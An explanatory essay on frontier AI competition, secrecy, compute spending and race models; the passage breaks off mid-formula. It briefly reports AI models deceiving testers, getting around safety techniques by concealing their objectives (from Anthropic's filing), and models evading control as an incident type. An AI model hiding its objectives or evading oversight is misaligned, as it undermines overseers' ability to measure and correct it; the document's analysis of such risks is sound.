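# Does competition over compute and capital make AI companies' secrecy and fear of being scooped a safety concern?

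## What do AI developers keep secret, and what does it mean to be scooped?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). These companies compete for customers, investors and, above all, computing power. Critics argue that this competition pushes them to hurry and to hide what they find, so that nobody outside can properly check a technology that might do great damage.

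Legislators have needed a more precise boundary than "near the highest level". *California SB 53* (2025), an AI transparency law, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the law's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Compute means the chips and running time needed to train and run AI models. Researchers need it to test whether ideas work at scale. The final training run and every answer to a customer also need compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025. SpaceXAI, probably the smallest of the five developers covered, had about 615,000. The ranges are wide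 (Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million), so even the ranking of the top developers is uncertain. OpenAI divided its 2025 supply roughly evenly between research and serving customers.

All this requires capital up front. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Rough estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* put the most expensive single training run far lower, at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times what OpenAI's GPT-4 cost in 2023. Commitments for later years are larger still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, puts Anthropic's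 compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and the money it has raised at $141 billion. Future customers or investors will have to cover the difference.

Compute is scarce in the sense that few companies can pay for enough of it in one place, often years in advance. Epoch AI points out that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the top developers, though their share may grow within a few years.

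### Five things a developer can withhold

Training methods include the choice of data, the design of the system and the techniques that make training work. Rivals lose most when a developer keeps these secret. A company at the frontier has to pay for experiments to find out which of many plausible research directions work, while a company some way behind can skip much of that cost, as Epoch AI explains. It can read publications, listen to rumours, study how the leading model behaves, or train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation). Secrecy also hinders scientists. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes firms that release a model's code and its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, but withhold the training data or the means of evaluation. Outsiders can then run the model but cannot repeat the developer's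 tests.

 

Publishing the recipe would not help every laboratory, because many could not afford to follow it. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), research groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge a claim about a frontier model, however much they know about the model. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar divide at elite AI conferences, where participation now correlates closely with access to specialised hardware.

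Scientific results are a different kind of secret, because withholding them mainly hurts scientists. A result may be a mathematical proof, a new enzyme or a discovery about how AI models learn. Some scientists will spend months on a problem that somebody has already solved, and others will miss the chance to check the work or build on it.

A developer can also keep an unreleased model secret. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it releases the model to the public. Such secrecy has little day-to-day effect on users, but regulators and the public may be preparing for weaker systems than the ones that exist. California requires a public report only when a developer makes a new model available to others. For internal use, a large developer sends summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every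 three months, and the public has no right to see them. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes closing this gap by barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days.

Safety findings are what a developer learns from testing, such as that a model deceives its testers or that a safeguard fails. Keeping them secret harms users who rely on the model and other developers, who may repeat the mistake. Large developers in California must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, and many put them in a system card, the document that reports a model's capabilities, tests and risks. Findings about internal models are harder to obtain. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with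 leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, that companies have many times not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally.

Incidents are things that have gone wrong, such as a theft of weights or a model that escapes control. Regulators need to know first because they may have to act. In California, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or gets hurt as a result. The reports stay confidential, and from 2027 the legislature and the governor will receive only an anonymized yearly summary, so rivals with the same weakness may learn of it late or not at all.

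### Three reasons for keeping quiet

Developers may withhold information to keep an advantage over rivals (commercial secrecy), because publishing it could help someone cause harm (safety-motivated secrecy), or to protect against theft. A description of how a company stores its weights, for example, would be useful to a thief even if it were of no use to a competitor. California's law lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reason for the removal permits.

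One decision can serve all these purposes. Suppose a company has a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers and keeps it in-house. Criminals cannot use it, rivals cannot distil it, and thieves have fewer ways to steal it. The company can also use the chips that would have served customers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found these motives mixed together. Many participants expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research to themselves. Ten mentioned limited compute, and six mentioned security or the spread of capabilities. One thought that $100,000 of compute might do research that would take $1 million in salaries.

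Safety can still be a sincere motive for secrecy. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. To judge a company's motive from outside, it helps to ask who still gets the information. Fear of misuse is a good reason not to publish a dangerous method, and there are serious arguments that such secrecy protects the public, but it is a poor reason to hide the model's existence from a regulator.

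### Losing credit and losing a market

To scoop a rival is to announce a result first, so that the rival, who was working on it too, loses the credit or the advantage. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the value of priority, the recognised credit for being first, in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. These researchers deposit each finished structure in a shared database, which hides it until about the time of publication. This let Hill and Stein find 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same structure without seeing each other's work.

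The scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations, or 79 for every 100 that the winners received, which is 44 percent of the total. That is a real loss, but far from winner-take-all. The split may be more unequal in pure mathematics, where a second proof of the same theorem probably adds less than a second experiment does.

Hill and Stein contrast priority races with patent races, in which inventors compete for profit. A frontier AI developer's position is closer to the inventor's. Better models attract customers, whose payments buy the compute for the next model, so a company that falls behind could find it increasingly hard to catch up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. But a company can survive being behind for a while. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models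 slipped in relative quality in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue still grew by 45 percent that quarter.

Credit and market position can also both be at stake in one announcement, because a famous proof is publicity for the model that found it. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to work on several famous problems after hearing rumours that others had solved two of them, according to its own account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

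### The argument in five steps

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) was an early statement of the worry about haste. It described a collective action problem in which each company might prefer to release only safe systems, yet believe it cannot because others would beat it to market. Regulators would struggle to step in, since they know much less than the developers. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. With secrecy added, the argument is as follows.

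1. The stakes and the costs of frontier AI are high, and few companies can pay them.
2. This rewards a company for hiding its results and for being first.
3. Developers respond to that reward.
4. Outsiders therefore see less, and developers take less care.
5. Serious harm becomes likelier.

The claim about cost is the easiest to check, because spending shows up in company accounts and power contracts. Rising spending and a short, stable list of leading developers would support it. A newcomer that reached the frontier cheaply would count against it. That could happen, since *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

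An AI company can have an incentive to keep secrets and move fast without acting on it. Historians quoted by Hill and Stein suggest that crystallography, the main technique of structural biology, became unusually secretive because projects were expensive and, once done, easy to imitate. Much the same is true of AI training methods. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) connects secrecy and speed in a formal model. In this model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Real releases are late and incomplete, so the result describes an ideal case. Evidence that open companies keep their customers and investors, or that second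 place earns nearly as much as first, would weaken the claim that companies benefit from secrecy and speed.

Showing that developers respond to the reward requires evidence about causes, such as a launch brought forward because of a rival's announcement or a drop in publication when competitors drew close. Equal secrecy in a company with no close rival would be evidence against it, as would a better explanation of the same conduct. The economist Tyler Cowen offers one in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026). Drawing on a book by Kevin Roose, he argues that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI already have plenty of money, distrust one another with very powerful AI, and sincerely believe that their own company should win. If Cowen is right, investors matter less than the argument implies. The companies would still be racing, though, since racing means developing more capable AI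 faster because of what rivals are doing or are thought to be doing, and distrust is as good a reason to do that as profit.

How much outsiders can see of a company's safety work is a separate question from how much care the company takes. A company might test a model thoroughly and publish almost nothing, or test it in a hurry and publish at length. Less detailed system cards and refusals to let outside evaluators in would be evidence that outsiders are seeing less, although confidential reports to a regulator would make public silence less worrying. Shorter testing or missing safeguards as competition tightens would be evidence that companies are taking less care. Chan and Manning complain about missing safeguards, but their complaint does not establish that competition is the reason. Companies also have a commercial reason to take care. OpenAI observed in 2019 that few people would pay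 much for a car without brakes. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that profit can favour safety where customers or regulators demand it, but warns that fierce competition may distort the calculation.

California law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Anthropic goes further in its share filing, which mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

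Nobody can measure how often such events happen by waiting for enough of them, so the evidence has to be indirect. Incidents that investigators traced to a skipped test or a withheld warning would support the link. Formal models can show how it might work. In the calibrated cases in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adding developers raises the total risk, even where each developer devotes a smaller share of its compute to research. Evidence that hurried developers had no more incidents than patient ones, or that secrecy had kept dangerous methods from people who would have used them, would count against the link. If secrecy did have that effect, it would lower the risk while haste raised it, and the total could rise or fall depending on which effect was stronger.

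## Why do expensive compute and concentrated capital reward secrecy?

AI companies commit to paying for compute years before they know what it will earn. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leases account for about $1.3 trillion, and some run for 30 years. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. The count is rough because each company reports these figures differently and some of the money is not for data centres.

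Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The four companies' total could reach $740 billion, up from roughly $410 billion in 2025. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in (negative free cash flow).

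Alphabet and Meta also have advertising revenue, but Anthropic has only its AI business. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company has signed deals that oblige it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months. *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's October share filing, gives a lower total of a little over $530 billion over eight to ten years. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Covering the next 12 months' commitments would take all of that revenue, and covering the full $900 billion would take more than 13 years. A model that customers think is the best makes it easier both to grow fast and to raise more money.

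### How long a lead lasts

A leading model usually stays ahead for a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best closed models on the market with the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Using benchmark scores, he estimated that in early December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. These figures probably understate the lead because they exclude models that the leading companies have not released.

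Closed models overtake one another even faster. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, two weeks after its previous model, and it immediately ranked first on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places.

Prices fall quickly too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At a steady rate, the cost would fall by almost half every three months, so a company that charges a premium for an ability only it can offer has to collect that premium quickly.

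### How methods get out

Ideas have traditionally reached competitors through published papers. In 2017, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, a design for processing text. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, and ChatGPT later became a serious competitor to Google's products. Google DeepMind has since tightened its rules on what researchers may publish.

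Employees who leave take their knowledge of a company's methods with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still forbids taking documents, but it does much less to stop researchers from using what they remember about which approaches failed, and that knowledge may be worth more than the code.

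Hackers can also expose a company's secrets. In October 2026, security testers used weaknesses in other firms' software to get into Anthropic's account on Slack, the messaging service where the company does much of its work, according to *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Distillation means training a new model on a leading model's answers to a very large number of questions, which a rival can do without an insider or a break-in. The rival gets some of the leading model's ability for a fraction of the cost, though it never learns how the original was trained. Distillation works better when the answers include the model's reasoning, because the new model can then learn the intermediate steps. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI had to fix a flaw in the interface it sells to software developers after fraudulent distillation on a massive scale.

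A company can respond by blocking suspicious accounts, showing less of the model's output, or not releasing the model at all. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem, from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outside researchers therefore couldn't check that text for signs that the model was planning to cheat or had misunderstood its task, though OpenAI could still monitor it internally.

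### What a secret is worth

A hypothetical company spends $3 billion to train a model. It earns an extra $500 million a month, after costs, for as long as the model is clearly the best available. A three-month lead brings in $1.5 billion, half of what the training cost. If keeping a new training method secret extends that lead by three more months, the secrecy is worth another $1.5 billion, and the company recovers the whole $3 billion.

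In general, a secret is worth the monthly advantage, times the extra months of lead, times the chance that the secret holds. If there is a 50 percent chance that the method leaks at once through one of the routes above, the expected value of hiding it falls to $750 million. If the $500 million is revenue instead of earnings, the value falls further, because the company must pay for compute to serve the extra customers. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu.

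An extra $500 million a month is a plausible figure. It would be about 9 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. It is much harder to say how much of any company's revenue depends on having the best model, since customers also stay out of habit or to avoid the trouble of switching.

The rule leaves out the $3 billion training cost because the company has already spent that money when it decides whether to publish. The secret would be worth $1.5 billion even if training had cost a tenth as much. High costs therefore cannot reward secrecy by themselves, and the argument about compute must depend on some other reason.

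A company that recovers only half of what it spent on a model has to ask investors to help fund the next one, and they may refuse if rivals have caught up. A company without rich owners or another profitable business, such as a search engine, may not survive that refusal, so it has reason to value three more months of lead at more than the $1.5 billion they bring in.

Savings on compute are another reason for secrecy. Many training secrets are ways to get the same result with fewer chips, so they save more money when the compute bill is larger. A method that let Anthropic do the same work with 10% less compute would save it up to $7 billion of the $70 billion due in the next 12 months. A university laboratory that spends $1 million a year on chips would save $100,000 with the same method, and would probably gain more from a well-cited paper.

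Expensive compute also reduces the incentive for secrecy, because a company gains little by hiding a method from rivals that cannot afford to use it. Very high costs should make companies relaxed about what universities and start-ups learn, and secretive towards the few competitors that could act on it. In practice, a company cannot publish for one group without the other reading it, so keeping a method from those few competitors means withholding it from everyone.

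### Announcing the result and hiding the method

Complete secrecy would be bad for business because customers need to know that a model is good before they pay for it, investors want evidence that their money is producing something, and researchers want colleagues elsewhere to know what they have done. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists had received and found that employers who let scientists publish could pay them less. A secretive AI company presumably has to pay more for the same people, though the extra expense may matter little at current salaries.

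Investors seem to follow the relative quality of models closely. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came out, the company's value on prediction markets fell by only about 4 percent. Mowshowitz thinks this was because traders already knew that its models had gone through a weak period. A company cannot easily hide a decline in its models from people who use them every day.

The easiest solution is to announce the result and keep the method secret. A benchmark score or a famous proof shows what a model can do but gives a rival very little help in building one. Google went further with Gemini 4 Carbon. It announced the model and its leading score when, as Mowshowitz complained, ordinary users could not try it.

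This pattern complicates the charge of secrecy, because companies tell the public a great deal about what their AI can do, often sooner than they would if they had no competitors to impress. They say much less about how they trained it. Even announcing a result helps rivals, who will put more compute into a problem once they know it can be solved.

Holding back a finished model is a separate decision, and in the example above it costs the company $500 million a month in lost revenue. This makes commercial sense only if using the model internally earns the company more, for instance by speeding up research on its successor, or if the company has too few chips to serve customers anyway.

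### What Anthropic tells its investors

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose information it could otherwise keep private. American securities law requires it to describe its finances and main risks, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. Anthropic published its filing on October 26, 2026, and raised about $81 billion the following month at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale on record. OpenAI does not plan to sell shares to the public until 2027.

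Anthropic's accounts show less immediate financial distress than its commitments might suggest. Compute and infrastructure cost it more than ten times its revenue in 2023 and 160 percent of its revenue in 2025, before the fall to 48 percent. It made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. Huxiu attributes most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year to a revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments, which used no cash. Anthropic has about $131 billion in hand, so the pressure to hide training methods comes from its later commitments, which it made on the assumption that it would still be at or near the front, rather than from next month's bills.

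Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as willing to let evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes that Anthropic also warns that stricter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Companies routinely list new regulation as a risk, but here Anthropic is also in effect saying that caution has a commercial cost when others do not share it.

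The safety warnings are unusually long and frank. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing before its own share sale, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", Nolan reports. An outsider could hardly have established this alone, and in this case Anthropic disclosed it because it was raising capital.

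Mowshowitz is less impressed, and thinks the company plays down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound as normal as possible. Both views can be right, because the warnings are extreme for a share prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Risk sections also help protect companies from lawsuits, so companies have a reason to list every conceivable danger and little reason to say which ones matter most.

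Anthropic has designed its control structure to keep shareholders from dictating its choices. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three main protections:

- As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.
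- A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board.
- A single special share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

The business partners who hold most of another class of stock get no vote with it. Public shareholders therefore cannot replace the board or force a sale, and an activist fund that wanted Anthropic to cut its safety testing would have no obvious way to make it do so. Most listed companies have much weaker protection from shareholder pressure.

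The founders' voting control leaves other pressures in place. Investors can still sell their shares or decline to buy new ones, and customers can leave. Ortutay notes that Anthropic would probably run through its cash quickly if it could not raise more. The founders may also want to race for their own reasons. If Cowen is right that the heads of these companies distrust one another with powerful AI, giving the founders more control could make racing more likely. The trust is supposed to check them, but according to Mowshowitz the founders and employees can together overrule it.

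### Would more rivals, or none, hide less?

If concentration causes secrecy, a market of many small developers should be more open. The arithmetic gives this some support. If the leader in the example had a tenth of the customers, it would earn an extra $50 million a month, and three more months of lead would be worth $150 million instead of $1.5 billion. With more teams at work, one of them would probably find the same method sooner, which would also shorten the extra lead.

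Small rivals have sometimes shared what they knew. *Collective Invention* (Allen, 1983) describes ironmakers in the Cleveland district of northern England in the nineteenth century who told one another how tall their furnaces were and how hot they ran them. Taller and hotter furnaces used less fuel, and each firm improved on what its neighbours had tried. They gave up little by sharing, because the information was a by-product of furnaces they were building anyway. AI developers, by contrast, pay for many of their experiments specifically to learn something that competitors do not know. Fifty small companies also probably could not each raise $3 billion for a training run, so a market like Cleveland's may not be possible in frontier AI.

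The open-weight models suggest that a company's openness depends more on whether it is behind than on its size. Amazon plans to spend more on capital projects this year than Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta, yet it gives away the weights of Ergo. A company six months behind has no lead to protect and can gain users by releasing its weights. Moonshot, the much smaller company that develops Kimi, is three months behind and also releases its weights. Two companies are weak evidence, and publishing weights is not the same as publishing the method that produced them. Still, both cases fit the idea that companies of any size hide what keeps them ahead. If so, breaking up the largest developers would not by itself make the leader more open.

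A monopolist would have no rival to scoop it, and some monopolists have shared their discoveries. In 1952, when AT&T controlled most of the American telephone system, its research arm, Bell Laboratories, held a symposium to teach other companies how to make transistors. But AT&T was regulated and the government was suing it under antitrust law, so it had good reason to look public-spirited.

An unregulated AI monopolist would still worry about new entrants, and it would have more to lose from one. Suppose it would lose $2 billion a month in earnings once a competitor arrived, and publishing a method carried a one in four chance of bringing that competitor to market three months earlier. The expected loss from publishing would be a quarter of $6 billion, or $1.5 billion, the same as the value of secrecy to the company in the earlier example. The monopolist might well develop AI more slowly,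 a possibility that formal race models cover, but it would have no commercial reason to disclose more. It would also have less need to impress customers with new results, and outsiders would have no competing model against which to check its claims.

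## When does a race between developers raise the risk of disaster?

Suppose, for illustration, that two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning it. One of them could skip a month of testing, which would raise its chance to 70 percent and add 5 percentage points to the risk of a disaster. Skipping would raise its expected winnings by 20 and its expected losses by 5 percent of whatever it would itself lose in a disaster. The developer therefore comes out ahead on average if that loss is under 400. It has no financial reason to count the losses to the rest of society, even if they could reach a million.

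The rival can make the same calculation. If both skip, each is back to an even chance, and the risk has risen by 10 points, assuming the two risks add up. The expected values below are for developers that would each lose 100 in a disaster.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 50 | 25 |
| Developer skips | 65 | 40 |

Skipping testing leaves a developer 15 better off whatever its rival does, but if both skip, each gets 40 instead of 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who owned both companies would have them both test, because the owner would get the prize whichever company won it.

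If skipping a month raised a developer's chance of winning by only 5 percentage points, it would benefit only a developer with less than 100 to lose. Competition is therefore most dangerous when a little speed greatly improves the chance of winning and the developer would bear little of the damage. Formal models also include other factors, such as how much competitors know about each other.

### What the teams know about one another

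*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which chance sets between zero and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

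A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, e. A team with no enmity therefore does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, so a weak team cannot catch a strong one just by dropping its precautions.

Each team picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others pick (a Nash equilibrium). Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge, with n teams:

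- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team has a 1 in n chance. A small cut in safety raises that chance by the size of the cut divided by μ, and it adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Weak teams take the most risk.
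- If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to 1, which is just low enough that the second team would gain nothing by undercutting it.

Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for a few sample values.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
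|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk of disaster falls when skill matters more to winning and when teams are less hostile to each other. It usually rises with the number of teams, but it can fall when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

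In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand in the race. A team that doesn't know whether it is far ahead or far behind must assume that a small cut in safety will probably not change who wins, whereas two teams that know they are level also know that any cut could decide the race. This complicates the view that secrecy is the problem, because a developer that publishes precise scores may show its closest rival how small the gap is.

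The result is weaker than it first looks because the safest case requires teams not to know their own capability, which is hard to imagine in a company that tests its models every day. The more realistic comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's, and either case can be safer. In the last row, full information lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and in their model lowering enmity lowers the risk.

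"Information" here means only knowing who is ahead. The model leaves out incident reports, failed safeguards and regulators who might act on them, so it gives no reason to hide incidents or failures. It also assumes that the first team to finish takes everything and ends the contest. The leads of a few months that AI companies have held so far do not seem to fit this assumption, though a lead might last much longer if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

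A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), applies similar ideas to states racing to use a dangerous military technology. In its model, when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states compete less if they discover they are far apart but have more reason to compete if they discover they are close. Races in the model are also usually more dangerous when a small lead has more influence on who wins.

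### Rumours

A false rumour can raise the risk of disaster by making a race look closer than it is. In the Armstrong model with full information and an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20 percent risk of disaster. If a rumour convinces the team that its rival is only 0.2 behind, it cuts its safety level to 0.2. The risk then rises to 80 percent, although nobody's capability has changed and accurate information would have kept it at 20 percent.

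The same rumour might make a team that is behind more cautious, because a team that believes its rival is out of reach has little to gain from cutting corners. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard that is not very capable holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In theory, then, a rumour that exaggerates a rival's progress does the most harm when it reaches a company that is ahead or nearly level.

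People may not give up so readily. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and could then end after any round, so players could not plan for the finish.

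The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, they found that the odds of a player choosing unsafe were nearly twice as high after a rival had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

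If company leaders behave like these players, a rumour that a rival is well ahead could make developers at the back of the race rush, as well as those at the front. It is far from certain that leaders do behave this way, because the players had small stakes and a setback hurt only the person who took the risk. The experiment is therefore evidence about competitive pressure, but not about how people treat a danger they share.

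AI companies are especially exposed to rumours because their progress is hard to measure from outside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, so rival states may reach different conclusions about who is stronger. Companies may also have a motive not to correct exaggerated impressions of their progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reviews earlier work on research races that describes firms disclosing progress to signal strength or to persuade rivals to drop out.

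### Seeing a rival slow down

The teams in the Armstrong model choose once, so they can use information about each other only to compete. Companies that watch each other over time can also use it to hold back together, because each can respond if the other stops holding back.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that keep developing a technology until they decide to stop for good. Every advance risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops beyond a certain point. If the news arrives late, whoever stops first loses ground while the rival carries on unaware. When the delay is long enough, both companies may race until disaster strikes, because neither gains by being the first to stop. In one worked example, this becomes possible when the news takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average, though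 outcomes in which both stop also remain possible.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped does not always help, and partial transparency can be worse than either more or less of it. If each company suspects that the other may never stop, whatever happens, a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it has confirmation. If both wait for confirmation, neither stops. In another example, each company thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. An arrangement to stop together then works if the average delay in learning what the rival has done is above about 2.3 periods or below about 0.6, but fails in between.

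*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same economists, examines unreleased models. It assumes that companies can slow down and speed up again, and that safety research advances at a steady pace. The danger depends on how far the most capable model is ahead of safety research. Companies race when the danger is low. When it is high, each has a selfish reason to keep to the pace of safety research, because a disaster would end its own profits. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can persist, and companies hold back if they expect that exceeding that pace would lead a rival to race.

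Hidden models weaken that threat. If safety research advances at half the companies' top speed and an internal model stays hidden for six months, a company that cheats gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. A longer delay gives the cheater a larger lead, and if the delay is long enough, the companies stop holding back. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

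Of these models, this one most clearly supports the claim that secrecy makes racing more dangerous, and it points to one kind of secret in particular. But it supports the claim only when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low enough, the companies race even when they can see everything, and if it is high enough, they hold back even when they can't. The companies in the model also agree on how dangerous the technology is, whereas the leaders of real AI companies disagree. A company whose leaders think the danger is small will race whatever its rivals reveal.

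### Why three developers go faster than they would together

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan quantifies the pressure to race. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the potential gains of all of them. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by 2.5.

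Slowing down gives safety research more time, which reduces the danger. Gan calls the reduction that would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay its hurdle. For N developers the racing hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

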